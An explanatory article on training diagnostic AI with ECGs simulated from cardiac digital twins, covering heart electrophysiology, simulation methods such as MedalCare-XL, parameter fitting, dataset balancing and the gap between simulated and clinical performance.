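# Training Medical AI on Simulated Signals from Cardiac Digital Twins, and Testing It on Real Patients

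## What cardiac digital twins are and why models are trained on their signals

A cardiac digital twin is a computer model of one person's heart. Its anatomy, and often its electrical properties, match data from that person, usually a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan and an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. Researchers can use the twin to calculate the ECG that a given fault in the heart would produce. They simulate thousands or millions of signals, each with a cause they chose, train a machine-learning model to make diagnoses from them, and apply that model to patients.

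How closely a twin must resemble its person is a matter of convention. *A Framework for the generation of digital twins of cardiac electrophysiology* (2021) requires a replica that matches "like-for-like all available clinical observations". In practice, the match is looser. Qian, Ugurlu and colleagues built 3,461 twins from the UK Biobank, a large British health study (*Developing cardiac digital twin populations powered by machine learning provides electrophysiological insights*, 2025). They reconstructed the shape of each person's ventricles from MRI (the anatomical twin), then tuned two electrical parameters until the simulated ECG reproduced two measured durations (the functional twin). They set every other parameter to a standard value from the literature, which left the speed of the electrical wave through a given person's heart muscle uncertain by roughly 12 to 14 percent either way.

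### The heartbeat as an electrical wave

Heart muscle contracts when an electrical wave passes through it. At rest, the inside of a ventricular muscle cell is about 90 millivolts below its surroundings. When the wave arrives, the voltage jumps to about +30 millivolts within a few milliseconds (depolarisation), stays high for a while, and then falls back (repolarisation). OpenStax's *Cardiac Muscle and Electrical Activity* describes the wave's normal route. It starts in the sinoatrial node, a clump of specialised cells in the wall of the right atrium, one of the heart's two upper chambers. It takes about 50 milliseconds to reach the atrioventricular node, the only electrical passage to the ventricles, the large lower chambers. Crossing that node takes another 100 milliseconds, which gives the atria time to finish emptying. The wave then runs down a fast-conducting bundle in the wall between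 the ventricles and out through the Purkinje fibres, which carry it to all the ventricular muscle in about 75 milliseconds.

The ECG records these events in order. The small P wave comes from the depolarisation of the atria. The QRS complex, a group of tall, sharp deflections, comes from the depolarisation of the ventricles, and the T wave from their repolarisation. The standard clinical ECG uses ten electrodes on the chest and limbs to produce 12 leads, each essentially a voltage difference between points on the body.

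If a beat starts somewhere in the ventricular muscle instead, the wave crosses the heart in a different order and the QRS complex changes shape. A run of fast beats from the ventricles is called ventricular tachycardia, which can kill. One treatment is catheter ablation. As MedlinePlus describes it, a cardiologist threads a thin tube through a blood vessel into the heart, measures the electrical activity from inside to find the source of the problem, and destroys the tissue there, leaving a small scar. Doctors usually use heat, though Merck Manuals' *Destroying Abnormal Heart Tissue (Ablation)* also lists freezing, lasers and short high-voltage pulses. The target is small, about a fifth of an inch (5 mm) according to Johns Hopkins Medicine, and the procedure can last four hours or more. Monaci, Gillette and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Localization of Focal Ventricular Tachycardia From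 Simulated Implanted Device Electrograms*, call the search for the source highly invasive and time-consuming, and note that the ablation succeeds only if the search finds the right place. A good estimate of the source from signals recorded on the skin, before anyone inserts a catheter, would therefore be useful.

### From heart to skin, and back

Calculating the signal on the skin from known activity in the heart is the forward problem of electrocardiography. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of the Forward Problem in Electrocardiographic Imaging*, write the relation as

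$$Y = AX + \varepsilon$$

where $X$ stands for the electrical sources in the heart, $Y$ for the voltages on the body surface, and $\varepsilon$ for whatever the model fails to account for. The matrix $A$ comes from the geometry of the heart and torso and from how well each tissue conducts. Given $A$, any $X$ yields a definite prediction for $Y$.

Going from $Y$ back to $X$ is the inverse problem, and it is much harder. *Noninvasive Cardiac Electrical Activity Mapping Systems* (Ballatore, Saglietto and colleagues, 2025) describes a cardiologist's reading of an ECG as a pragmatic attempt at it. Different patterns of activity in the heart can produce the same signals on the skin, so the answer need not be unique. It is also unstable, because the body weakens fine spatial detail on its way to the surface. *AI-Powered Noninvasive Electrocardiographic Imaging Using the Priori-to-Attention Network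 (P2AN)* makes this point about imaging methods in particular. If the torso shrinks a fine pattern a hundredfold, recovering it requires multiplying the recording by a hundred, which amplifies the noise by the same factor.

One way around this is to search for parameters that reproduce a target ECG. In *Simulation-based digital twinning of activation and repolarisation sequences from the ECG*, Coleman, Camps and colleagues (2025) start with many candidate parameter sets for one heart and compute an ECG from each. They replace the candidates whose ECGs fit the target worst with slightly altered copies of the best, and repeat until the fit stops improving. This uses only forward simulation, but the search has to start again for every patient.

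Training a neural network on simulated pairs moves that labour to before the patient arrives. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain the idea with a thrown ball. The task is to infer the angle of a throw, $\theta$, from the distance $x$ that the ball travelled. A simulator turns an angle into a distance, with some random wind and measurement error. They draw 1,000 angles from a prior (a distribution of plausible angles), simulate a throw for each, and fit a network $q_\phi(\theta \mid x)$ to the 1,000 pairs by minimising

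$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(\theta, x)}\left[-\log q_\phi(\theta \mid x)\right].$$

The loss is low when the network assigns high probability to the angle that produced each distance. Training only requires running the simulator forwards, so nobody has to invert the physics. Once trained, the network estimates the angle for a new distance in a single pass, which is called amortised inference. For the heart, $\theta$ might be the starting point of a beat or the site of a scar, and $x$ the ECG.

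The ball example also shows what can happen when more than one answer fits the same measurement. A distance of 13 metres can come from a low throw or a high one, but hardly from anything in between. A network that outputs a single angle, trained to minimise squared error, will tend towards the average of the two, which would not have sent the ball 13 metres. Cardiac networks that output a single position could make the same kind of error. A network that outputs a probability distribution can avoid it by putting a peak at each answer.

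A more basic limit is that such a network approximates the inverse of the *simulator*, which is useful for a patient only to the extent that the simulator resembles the patient. If no choice of parameters can make the two match, statisticians call the simulator misspecified. Deistler and colleagues warn that misspecification can severely distort the results, and newer methods, such as the one in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), are still being designed to address it.

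### Three uses that share a name

A medical team can build a twin of one patient's heart and experiment on it. Coleman and colleagues mention virtual pacing, which tests whether an arrhythmia can start in that heart, and trial runs of devices and drugs. Qian and colleagues point to prospective patient studies of early twins in ventricular tachycardia, atrial fibrillation and cardiomyopathy. In these uses, the team gets its answer from the simulation itself and doesn't need a diagnostic network.

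Digital twins can also produce training data for AI models. Gillette, Gsell and colleagues (2023), in *MedalCare-XL*, modelled the ventricles and torsos of 13 healthy volunteers, added 125 atrial shapes generated from a statistical model of atrial anatomy rather than copied from real people, and published 16,900 simulated ECGs. A set of simulated hearts like this, used to represent a patient population, is called a virtual cohort. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Physiology and Anatomy Aware Inverse Inference of Myocardial Infarction*, used twins to train a network that infers the location of an infarct (tissue that died in a heart attack) from a patient's heart geometry and ECG. The simulated hearts are not needed after training, and the patients being diagnosed may never have had a twin.

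Some training signals don't come from a physical model. *ECGTwin* (2025) describes a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples. It takes a patient's earliest ECG and a desired cardiac condition and produces new ECGs to match. The paper calls these ECGs digital twins and uses them to adapt a classifier to that patient. They are generated by a neural network, whereas the signals of Gillette and colleagues are simulated with a physical model. A generated ECG is labelled with the requested condition, but no equation of wave propagation guarantees that a heart with that condition would produce that trace. Evidence that one kind of data works in training is therefore not evidence that the other does.

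### Why simulate at all

Researchers train models on simulated signals mainly for the labels. Clinicians differ in expertise and judgement, so the labels in an archive of real ECGs are partly opinion. In a simulation, the researcher places the infarct before computing the signal, so its location is known. Simulations also provide quantities that can hardly be measured in patients. Coleman and colleagues wanted to check inferred repolarisation times throughout the ventricular wall but had no invasive measurements to compare them with, so they used 18 detailed simulations in which the true times were known.

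Simulation also lets researchers choose which cases a training set covers. A clinical archive includes only people who came to the hospital, and Gillette and colleagues note that this brings gender bias and an uneven spread of diseases. They divided their own simulated set equally among healthy controls and seven pathologies. Monaci and colleagues spread about 4,000 simulated tachycardias evenly over the left ventricle, regardless of how often patients' arrhythmias begin at each spot. Simulated signals are also easier to share without compromising privacy. Anyone may download the MedalCare-XL signals under an open licence, while the volunteers' own data can't be released without further ethics approval and consent.

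Covering all groups equally has a drawback, though. In terms of the ball example, the mix of cases in the training set acts as the prior. A classifier trained on eight groups of equal size will therefore give a rare disease a prior probability far above its frequency in the clinic, unless someone corrects for this afterwards.

### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap puts a number on what a model loses in the move to patients:

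$$\text{gap} = E_{\text{clinical}} - E_{\text{simulated}}$$

Both terms are errors of the same trained model on the same task, one on recordings from patients and the other on simulated signals that were not used in training. A model that is equally inaccurate on both has a gap of zero, so the gap does not measure the model's quality. Part of the gap may also come from errors in the measurement that provides the reference answer in patients.

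Simulated signals differ from real ones partly because they represent different populations. The ventricles in MedalCare-XL came from healthy volunteers aged 30 to 65, and the researchers added infarcts and conduction blocks to these anatomies. A real patient with an old infarct may be eighty and have enlarged ventricles, and the training data include no signals from a heart like that.

Wrong or missing physics is another source of mismatch between simulated and real signals. Zhang and colleagues recount an experiment by Bear and colleagues, who recorded simultaneously from the heart surface and the skin of closed-chest pigs. Models that treated the torso as one uniform material got the pattern of skin voltages wrong in places, and adding lungs, fat and muscle reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Much of the error was in the voltage reference and the peak amplitudes, which probably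 matters less to a network whose inputs have all been rescaled. This is still misspecification in the strict sense, because no choice of conduction speed can make up for lungs missing from the model.

Recording equipment also alters real signals. Hospitals filter their ECGs to different degrees, and filtering changes sharp features such as the QRS complex. Ballatore and colleagues report that a commercial mapping vest's default 50 Hz low-pass filter was enough to lower its agreement with catheter recordings from inside the heart. A network trained on signals with a single filter setting and one method of adding noise can perform worse on recordings that differ in these ways, even if the simulated heart is perfect.

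Finally, the same label can mean different things in simulated and clinical data. "Infarction" in MedalCare-XL means that the researchers made a region of the model electrically dead, while in a clinical archive it means that somebody diagnosed one. A small scar that clinicians would miss is therefore labeled an infarct in the simulated set but normal in the archive, and a network that correctly detected it in a real patient would be scored as wrong.

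How much a simulator's misspecification harms predictions on real data depends on the task. The simulators in *Leveraging Cardiovascular Simulations for In-Vivo Prediction of Cardiac Biomarkers* (2024) are misspecified, but they accurately represent the relation between beat length and heart rate, and a model trained on simulated data to predict heart rate works well on real measurements.

Finding where a beat begins leaves far less room for error. In *Non-invasive Localization of the Ventricular Excitation Origin Without Patient-specific Geometries*, Pilia, Schuler and colleagues (2022) trained networks for this task on simulated signals alone and measured their localisation error, the distance between the predicted and true starting points. The median error was under 3 mm on simulated hearts not used in training, but more than 30 mm on recordings from 37 patients. The error on patients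 was at least six times the width of the spot that an ablation typically destroys.

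## Building the simulated training set

To create a labelled ECG file by simulation, researchers start with the shape of a heart. They then decide how the muscle fibres run, which equations describe the electrical wave, how to model the signal's path to the skin and how much each quantity may vary. MedalCare-XL is a good example of these steps because Gillette and colleagues published their simulation settings along with the signals.

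### Anatomy and fibres

The direct way to obtain a heart shape is to scan a person. Gillette and colleagues scanned 13 volunteers twice each, once for the whole torso and once for the heart at a resolution of 0.7 mm. The volunteers kept their ECG electrodes on in the scanner, so the images also show the electrode positions. Software then separated heart muscle, blood, lungs and other tissue and filled them with a mesh of small elements. This produced detailed models of the heart and torso, but only for 13 people.

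Automation has since made much larger numbers possible. Ugurlu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiac digital twins at scale from MRI*, applied one pipeline to the scans of about 55,000 UK Biobank participants. These scans are coarser, with slices typically 8 mm thick. The wall of the right ventricle is too thin to trace in them, so the pipeline sets it to 3 mm for everyone. The left ventricle is also inexact. In a test group of 731 people, the meshes contained 113 g of left-ventricular muscle on average, compared with 92 g when experts traced the images by hand.

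For the atria, Gillette and colleagues used a statistical shape model, which describes any shape as an average plus a mixture of typical deformations:

$$s = \bar{s} + \sum_i \lambda_i m_i$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average shape, each $m_i$ is one way in which real shapes tend to differ, and $\lambda_i$ sets how far to go in that direction. Varying the values of $\lambda_i$ can produce thousands of new atria. *Computerized Modeling of Electrophysiology and Pathoelectrophysiology of the Atria* (Dössel and Loewe, 2025) reports that this model was built from 47 segmented atria and that its first 24 deformations account for 95 percent of the variation in shape. The new atria are unlikely to have a feature that none of the 47 had.

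Gillette and colleagues made 80 atria of normal volume and 45 with an enlarged left atrium. They took 25 torsos from a similar model of the human body. They rotated the atria by up to 20 degrees and shifted them by up to 10 mm along each axis. All the atrial walls are 3 mm thick, whereas Dössel and Loewe put the real thickness at 1 to 4 mm, depending on the region.

The mesh also needs fibre directions, because the wave runs faster along muscle fibres than across them. Clinical MRI can't supply these for the atria, where the wall is in places only one or two millimetres thick, about the size of a single image element, and the fibres on its inner and outer sides often run in different directions. Modellers therefore assign fibre directions by rule. In the MedalCare-XL ventricles, the fibre angle changes from +60 degrees at the inner surface to −60 degrees at the outer surface in every heart.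 The wave travels at 0.6 metres per second along the fibres, and at half and a quarter of that speed in the two directions across them. Five starting sites, on a thin inner layer that conducts at 2 metres per second, stand in for the Purkinje fibres.

### Moving the wave

The most detailed equations in common use, the bidomain equations, follow the voltage inside and outside the cells separately. Dössel and Loewe give a typical cost of several hours for one heartbeat. The monodomain model needs only one voltage, $V$, the difference across the cell membrane:

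$$C_m \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} = \frac{1}{\chi}\,\nabla\cdot(\sigma\nabla V) - I_{\text{ion}}$$

The first term on the right is the current arriving from neighbouring tissue, and $I_{\text{ion}}$ is the current through the cell's own ion channels. $C_m$ is the capacitance of the membrane, $\chi$ is the membrane area per unit of volume, and $\sigma$ is the conductivity of the tissue. The model simplifies the problem by assuming that conductivity varies with direction in the same proportions inside and outside the cells. *A Cyclical Fast Iterative Method for Simulating Reentries in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (2024) gives defibrillation as a case where this assumption fails, but describes the model as adequate for most other purposes. Even so, the model needs a very fine mesh, which makes it slow.

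The eikonal model gives up on voltage and calculates only $T(x)$, the time at which the wave reaches each point:

$$\sqrt{\nabla T^{\top} M\, \nabla T} = 1$$

The matrix $M$ holds the squared conduction speeds in each direction. If the speed $v$ is the same in all directions, the equation reduces to $|\nabla T| = 1/v$, so the arrival time increases by $1/v$ per unit of distance. *Inference of ventricular activation properties from non-invasive electrocardiography* (2020) treats this as a shortest-path problem and puts the reduction in computation at up to a factor of a thousand. The model ignores how wavefront curvature and the blood next to the muscle affect speed. In its standard form, it also gives each point a single arrival time, so it can't represent a wave that circles back on itself, as happens in many arrhythmias. To obtain voltages, the modeller starts a ready-made action potential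 (the rise and fall in voltage of one cell) at each point when the wave arrives.

Reaction-eikonal models are a compromise that takes arrival times from the eikonal equation but computes the action potential with a cell model, with or without the exchange of current between neighbouring cells. Camps, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing 12-lead ECG and MRI data to personalise repolarisation profiles*, quote 197 seconds per simulation with the exchange and 8 seconds without it, but warn that leaving it out produces abrupt jumps in voltage and distorts the T wave. Their own version smooths the voltages afterwards and takes about 6 seconds.

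MedalCare-XL uses the eikonal model for the atria and the reaction-eikonal model without exchange for the ventricles, so its T waves are open to that objection. But these models cut the computing time for 16,900 beats from almost six years (at three hours each) to a day and a half (at eight seconds each).

For a normal heartbeat, simplifying the model seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Dössel and Loewe report that Nagel and colleagues ran all four kinds of model in healthy and fibrotic atria and got nearly identical results when the tissue conductivities were the same. Switching to another published set of conductivities changed the arrival times more than switching equations did.

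### Reaching the electrodes

The forward problem comes next. For the ventricles, Gillette and colleagues used lead fields. A lead field $Z_\ell$ describes how strongly a small current at each point of the heart would show up in lead $\ell$. It depends only on the anatomy and the conductivities, so researchers can compute it once per heart and reuse it for every beat:

$$\text{ECG}_\ell(t) = \int_{\text{heart}} G\,\nabla Z_\ell \cdot \nabla V(x,t)\, dx$$

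where $G$ is the conductivity inside the cells. Each sample of the ECG is thus a weighted sum over the whole heart. During the QRS complex most of it comes from the wavefront, where the voltage changes steeply from one point to the next.

The atrial signals came from two other methods. The boundary element method solves for the voltage on the surfaces between tissues and treats each tissue as uniform. The infinite volume conductor method is cruder. It places the heart in an endless uniform material, with no skin where the current stops. In the comparison by Nagel and colleagues, it did not give a precise ECG, especially in the chest leads.

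Gillette and colleagues used the cruder method for healthy atria and for fibrosis, but boundary elements for enlarged left atria and for blocked conduction between the atria. Because the method changes with the diagnosis, a network that has to separate healthy P waves from those of an enlarged atrium could succeed partly by detecting which method produced the signal, a clue that is absent in real patients.

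Amplitudes are hard to get right at this step. In *Accurate and Efficient Cardiac Digital Twin from Surface ECGs*, Grandits, Gillette and colleagues (2024) had to multiply their lead fields by 0.32 to bring a detailed model's ECG into the clinical range. Camps and colleagues rescale the signals instead of trying to predict absolute voltages.

A neural network may eventually replace the whole calculation. *Towards Deep Learning Surrogate for the Forward Problem in Electrocardiology*, by Ogbomo-Harmitt, Magnetti and colleagues, describes a network trained on two-dimensional patches of simulated tissue. It reproduced the simulator's output almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$), but it also reproduces the simulator's simplifications, including the assumption that the tissue's surroundings are uniform.

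### Parameters, diseases and labels

A healthy ventricular simulation in MedalCare-XL has 20 adjustable parameters. Most of them set the position, size and timing of the starting sites, or how long the muscle stays depolarised in different regions. Gillette and colleagues drew the values by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into $n$ equal slices for $n$ samples and uses every slice once, pairing the slices of different parameters at random. This covers each parameter's range evenly, but most combinations of values are never sampled. Splitting each of the 20 ranges into a low and a high half gives $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations, and a few thousand simulations leave nearly all of them untried. For the atria, the researchers drew each value at random from a uniform range, such as 0.57 to 0.85 metres per second for the speed across the fibres in most of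 the tissue.

They held the conduction speed of the ventricular muscle constant. This is surprising because, when Qian and colleagues tested 20 electrical properties of the tissue in ten representative people, this speed accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in QRS duration. The spread of QRS durations in the healthy simulated ECGs still agrees with clinical ECGs, so differences in anatomy and starting sites must have compensated for the fixed speed. But a network trained on this set would have no examples of a QRS complex that is long because healthy-looking muscle conducts slowly.

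Gillette and colleagues simulated disease by changing the heart model. For a bundle branch block, they removed all the starting sites from one ventricle. They placed infarcts in the territory of one of three arteries, through either the full thickness of the wall or its inner 30 percent, and surrounded each with a border that conducts at 0.15 metres per second. For atrial fibrosis, they replaced 5 to 45 percent of the muscle with patches in which half the cells block the wave and the rest slow it down. For first-degree atrioventricular block, a delay between atria and ventricles, they left the heart model unchanged and lengthened the gap between the P wave and the QRS complex to more than 200 milliseconds.

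Because the parameter files are public, the signals can be labelled in much more detail than a diagnosis gives. The same infarct signals can train a classifier or a network that estimates where the infarct lies. However, the class sizes need checking before training. The paper describes the ECGs as equally distributed over eight groups, but it also gives about 1,300 ECGs per disease class, which implies 13 classes in the total of 16,900. The figures agree if the six subtypes of infarction count as separate classes, in which case almost half of the ECGs show an infarct.

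### Joining atria and ventricles

At this stage, MedalCare-XL consists of P waves from one set of hearts and QRS complexes with T waves from another. Gillette and colleagues combined them using PTB-XL, a large public archive of clinical ECGs. They measured the amplitudes of the P wave and the QRS peak in lead II of its healthy recordings, fitted a joint normal distribution to them, and used it to scale each simulated QRS complex to its P wave. They drew the interval between the waves from a similar distribution and filled it with a smooth curve. They then repeated each beat at slightly irregular intervals to make a ten-second signal, stretching or shrinking the part after the QRS complex to fit each interval.

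Joining the signals this way assumes that the atria and ventricles are independent once the amplitudes and intervals are realistic. The P wave and QRS complex may come from torsos of different builds, and scaling them to lead II can't make the other eleven leads consistent. The amplitude statistics describe healthy people, although most of the classes are diseases. In patients, a failing left ventricle often enlarges the left atrium, but the joined signals don't include any effect of disease in one chamber on another. Since the intervals come from clinical statistics, a network that relies on them is learning more from PTB-XL than from the physics.

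Gillette and colleagues considered models with all four chambers, but found that the existing ones varied too little in anatomy. *Graph-Based ECG Synthesis with Activation-Consistency Certification and Diagnostics-Aware Morphology Curation* (2026) describes a pipeline with atria, ventricles and conduction system in a single model, so the atrial and ventricular parts don't need to be joined. It keeps the torso, heart position and electrodes fixed in all experiments, so it lacks variation that MedalCare-XL has.

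In the last step, Gillette and colleagues added noise that imitates moving electrodes, body movement and a drifting baseline. The signal-to-noise ratio is 15 to 20 decibels, meaning the signal has roughly 30 to 100 times the power of the noise. The simulated ECGs lack electrical interference and large baseline drift, and this helped cardiologists recognise them as simulated. Every signal comes in clean, noisy and filtered versions, and the suggested training and test sets have no anatomy in common.

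### Fitting a twin to one person

Unlike the MedalCare-XL signals, a digital twin's simulated signals have to match a particular person's ECG, at least in some respects. Researchers have to find parameters that produce this match.

Camps and colleagues show the full procedure on three healthy people. They build a ventricular mesh from the MRI and place virtual electrodes on the torso by rule, because clinicians don't record electrode positions during a routine ECG. They then search for the starting sites and conduction speeds that best reproduce the QRS complex. With those fixed, they search for the six parameters that shape the T wave: the shortest and longest action potential durations, and how the duration changes along four directions in the heart. The search works much like the one by Coleman and colleagues. The T-wave search took 18 hours per person on a desktop computer, and the simulated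 ECGs reached a correlation of about 0.9 with the recordings.

Qian and colleagues needed a quicker method because they built more than 3,800 twins, 359 of them from patients with ischaemic heart disease and the rest from UK Biobank participants. They first worked out which of their model's 65 uncertain parameters mattered. Muscle conduction speed dominated the QRS duration, and the strength of two potassium currents dominated the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. They therefore fitted these two parameters, which took about 45 minutes per twin. They built twins for 80 percent of the 4,326 UK Biobank participants they started with.

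A twin fitted to two durations can still produce the wrong waveform. In ten representative participants, only 56 percent of the leads had a correlation above 0.5 between the simulated and recorded QRS complex. The average correlation was 0.40 in the chest leads and close to zero in the limb leads. Much of the mismatch probably comes from the torso, because all the twins use the same one.

Researchers can still use these twins to study durations. Men's QRS complexes were 9 percent longer than women's, but the fitted conduction speeds were the same, so Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to men's larger hearts. In patients with fascicular block, a fault in the fast-conducting fibres, they found a 17 percent lower conduction speed in the muscle, which they count in favour of the method. However, the model gives every heart a healthy conduction system, so a delay in that system can only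 appear as slow muscle. The twin then matches the patient's QRS duration, but quite possibly for the wrong reason, which would matter a great deal if someone used the fitted speed as a training label.

### Different causes, same ECG

Even a perfect match to all 12 leads doesn't establish what caused the signal. Only eight of the leads are independent, so at any moment the ECG gives eight numbers about a heart with many thousands of mesh points. Each number is a sum over the whole heart, so changes in two places can cancel out.

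Grandits and colleagues measured how much activation times can vary while still producing nearly the same ECG. They used the QRS complex of a very detailed simulated heart, with 907 points where Purkinje fibres meet the muscle, to try to recover the heart's activation times. Their algorithm adjusts the positions and timings of 300 starting sites by following the gradient of the error. They ran it 20 times from random starting values. All 20 solutions matched the target ECG with a correlation above 0.994, but their activation times differed from one another by about 18 milliseconds on average, when the whole activation takes less than 100 milliseconds. One place on the inner wall of the left ventricle was among the first to activate in one solution and among the last in another.

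Going from the 12-lead ECG to 128 electrodes lowered the average error in activation time only slightly, from 20.1 to 19.0 milliseconds. Anatomical knowledge helped more, reducing the error with 12 leads to 14.6 milliseconds when the researchers allowed starting sites only within 2.5 mm of the heart's inner surface and only in regions where Purkinje fibres normally run. These results assume that the anatomy, the torso and the conduction speeds are known exactly. In a real patient they are not, so the range of possible solutions is wider.

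One response is to keep many solutions. Camps and colleagues define a twin as an "envelope" of parameter sets that all fit the ECG acceptably, and they run their drug simulations on a sample of these sets. They first fix the activation sequence at its single best fit, so the envelope covers only the T-wave parameters and probably understates the uncertainty.

This ambiguity is less of a problem for training data than it may seem, because a simulated ECG is correctly labeled with the parameters that produced it, even if they are wrong for the person who was scanned. If the training set includes several parameter combinations that produce nearly the same ECG, a network that outputs a distribution can also learn that the answer is uncertain. The label becomes unreliable when someone uses the fitted parameters as ground truth for the patient's *recorded* ECG.

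### Checking fitted twins against detailed simulations

In 2025, Coleman and colleagues tested their fitting, which relied on a fast model, against detailed simulations from a much slower monodomain model. The inferred activation times were off by 6.5 milliseconds on average and had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the true times. Repolarisation times were harder to infer, with an average error of 11 milliseconds and a correlation of 0.63 in normal hearts. In hearts with a region of delayed repolarisation in the septum, the wall between the ventricles, the average error was 14 milliseconds and the correlation was 0.65.

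The method found the abnormal region in five of six cases, and in the sixth it placed the delay in the right ventricle. The order of the steps partly explains this failure, because any error in activation carries over to repolarisation. When the researchers supplied the true activation times, the correlation in the failed case rose from 0.28 to 0.63.

In 2026, Coleman, Camps and colleagues reported a larger test in *In Silico Validation of Ventricular Activation Sequences Inferred from 12-Lead ECGs*, using 98 anatomies, 66 of them from patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. The correlation for activation times was 0.74, lower than in the six earlier cases, and varied widely between hearts (standard deviation 0.19). The QRS complexes matched much more closely and consistently, at 0.91 (standard deviation 0.04), so a good match to the ECG is a poor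 guide to whether the activation map behind it is correct.

The fast model in this test still recovered the general pattern even though it ignored fibre directions, which the target simulations included. This is somewhat reassuring about rule-based fibres, at least for activation. But the targets in both studies are simulations, and the 2025 study used the same cell model for the targets and the fits. The errors show how much accuracy is lost by replacing a detailed simulator with a fast one. With patients, the mismatch between the detailed simulator and the real heart adds further error.

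### Even coverage or true frequencies

A training set can cover all cases evenly or match how often they occur. Covering them evenly gives a network enough examples of rare diseases to learn from. If the set matched real frequencies, a disease that affects one person in a thousand would account for only about 17 of 16,900 ECGs.

For the diagnosis itself, this conflict has a standard solution. Train on even classes, then correct the output. If a network gives a disease the probability $p$, its share of the training set was $\pi_{\text{train}}$ and its share among the clinic's patients is $\pi_{\text{clinic}}$, the corrected probability $p'$ follows from

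$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{clinic}}/(1-\pi_{\text{clinic}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

Suppose half the training signals show the disease, but only 1 percent of the clinic's patients have it. If the network outputs 90 percent, the correction lowers the odds from 9 to 9/99, which gives a probability of about 8 percent. The formula is valid only if the training signals in each class, with and without the disease, look like those of real patients in that class.

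Sampling also affects which anatomies the training set represents. Gillette and colleagues list a uniform range of −3 to 3 for the coefficients of their atrial shape model. If these are standard deviations, as is usual in such models, a third of the draws for any one coefficient lie more than 2 from the mean, compared with about one in twenty in the population the model was built from. This covers unusual atria well but underrepresents ordinary ones. Some researchers deliberately widen the ranges beyond realistic values, a technique called domain randomisation.

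Sampling each parameter independently also loses the correlations between parameters. Qian and colleagues found that heavier people had larger hearts and slightly faster conduction, and that conduction was slower in participants over 65. Drawing heart size and conduction speed separately will produce many pairs that are rare in reality and too few of the common ones. Large cohorts of digital twins could supply the joint distribution, but only for the fitted parameters and only for the kind of people who volunteer for UK Biobank.

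Ugurlu and colleagues created their public set of 1,423 meshes by sorting participants by sex, year of age and unit of body mass index, then averaging the hearts in every group with at least three members. If each mesh is used once, all groups have equal weight, whether they contain three people or a hundred. A user who wants true frequencies can weight the meshes by group size, but this can't restore individual differences lost in averaging, such as an 80-year-old's oddly shaped ventricle.

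## Checking the simulated signals against real ones

Plausible parameters can still produce implausible signals, so researchers compare a simulated set with clinical recordings before they train on it. For MedalCare-XL, Gillette and colleagues compared measurements from simulated and real ECGs and asked cardiologists to tell the two apart. Both checks can reveal serious flaws, but a neural network may respond to differences that neither check detects.

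### Comparing features

Gillette and colleagues ran the same software over their simulated signals and over PTB-XL, the clinical archive, to measure features such as the length of the QRS complex and the height of the T wave. These are the averages and standard deviations for healthy people in lead II:

| Feature | Clinical (PTB-XL) | Simulated (MedalCare-XL) |
|---|---|---|
| P-wave duration (ms) | 136 ± 12 | 128 ± 14 |
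| PQ interval (ms) | 159 ± 24 | 127 ± 23 |
| QRS duration (ms) | 122 ± 16 | 126 ± 14 |
| QT interval (ms) | 420 ± 63 | 317 ± 24 |
| Time between beats (ms) | 880 ± 144 | 758 ± 54 |
| T-wave height (mV) | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.49 ± 0.22 |

Only the QRS durations have nearly the same distribution in the simulated and real signals. Most of the other simulated features cover just part of the clinical range, and the T-wave heights fall outside it. The T-wave mismatch is even larger in the second chest lead, where the simulated waves average 1.47 mV, compared with 0.33 mV in patients. Gillette and colleagues attribute this mismatch to differences in repolarisation across the ventricles, which physiologists know exist but can't yet specify for a whole population.

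The simulated QT intervals are short partly because the simulated hearts beat faster, and the QT interval shrinks as heart rate rises. But a gap remains after the usual correction, which divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds. The corrected interval is about 448 ms in the clinical signals and 364 ms in the simulated ones. A network trained on this set would get almost no examples of a QT interval as long as the clinical average.

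The comparison is more encouraging for diseases, because features shift in the same direction from healthy to diseased in both the simulated and real signals, even where the absolute values differ. The researchers could not check atrial fibrosis or blocked conduction between the atria against PTB-XL, because it has no recordings with those labels.

Even if every feature had the right distribution, the simulation could still combine features in unrealistic ways. Suppose two features each have the same bell-shaped distribution in the simulation as in patients, but their correlation is 0.9 in patients and zero in the simulation. About one simulated signal in 40 would have the first feature more than a standard deviation above average and the second more than a standard deviation below, a combination found in fewer than one patient in 100,000.

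Gillette and colleagues argue that unrealistic combinations are unlikely in MedalCare-XL because they drew several of the intervals jointly from clinical statistics, but their own measurements give some reason to doubt this. The PQ interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, so it contains the whole P wave. In lead II, the simulated PQ intervals average 127 ms and the P waves 128 ms. Each average looks unremarkable on its own, but together they mean that in some signals the measured P wave is longer than the interval that should contain it. The software may have misplaced the boundaries on unfamiliar waveforms.

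Networks use combinations of ECG features. Nagel and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invasive and Quantitative Estimation of Left Atrial Fibrosis Based on P Waves*, simulated 540,000 ECGs and found no single P-wave feature whose range separated fibrosis from normal variation in anatomy. A network given all the features could still estimate how much of the atrium was fibrotic.

Lawson, Drovandi and colleagues (2017), in *Unlocking datasets by calibrating populations of models to data density*, show how a population of simulations can misrepresent patients when researchers check only ranges. They simulated action potentials of atrial cells, varied the strength of 11 ion currents, and compared the results with measurements from patients. Researchers commonly keep every simulation whose features all fall within the observed ranges. With two features, this accepts simulations from anywhere in a rectangle,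 even if the patients fill only a diagonal strip of it. Of 10,000 simulated cells, 1,319 fell within the ranges for patients in normal rhythm, but too many of these had short action potentials with high peaks, because the cell model tends to produce them. The researchers then searched for simulations where the patient data were dense and discarded the surplus. This reduced their measure of mismatch from 2.76 to 1.36, on a scale where 5.83 means no overlap.

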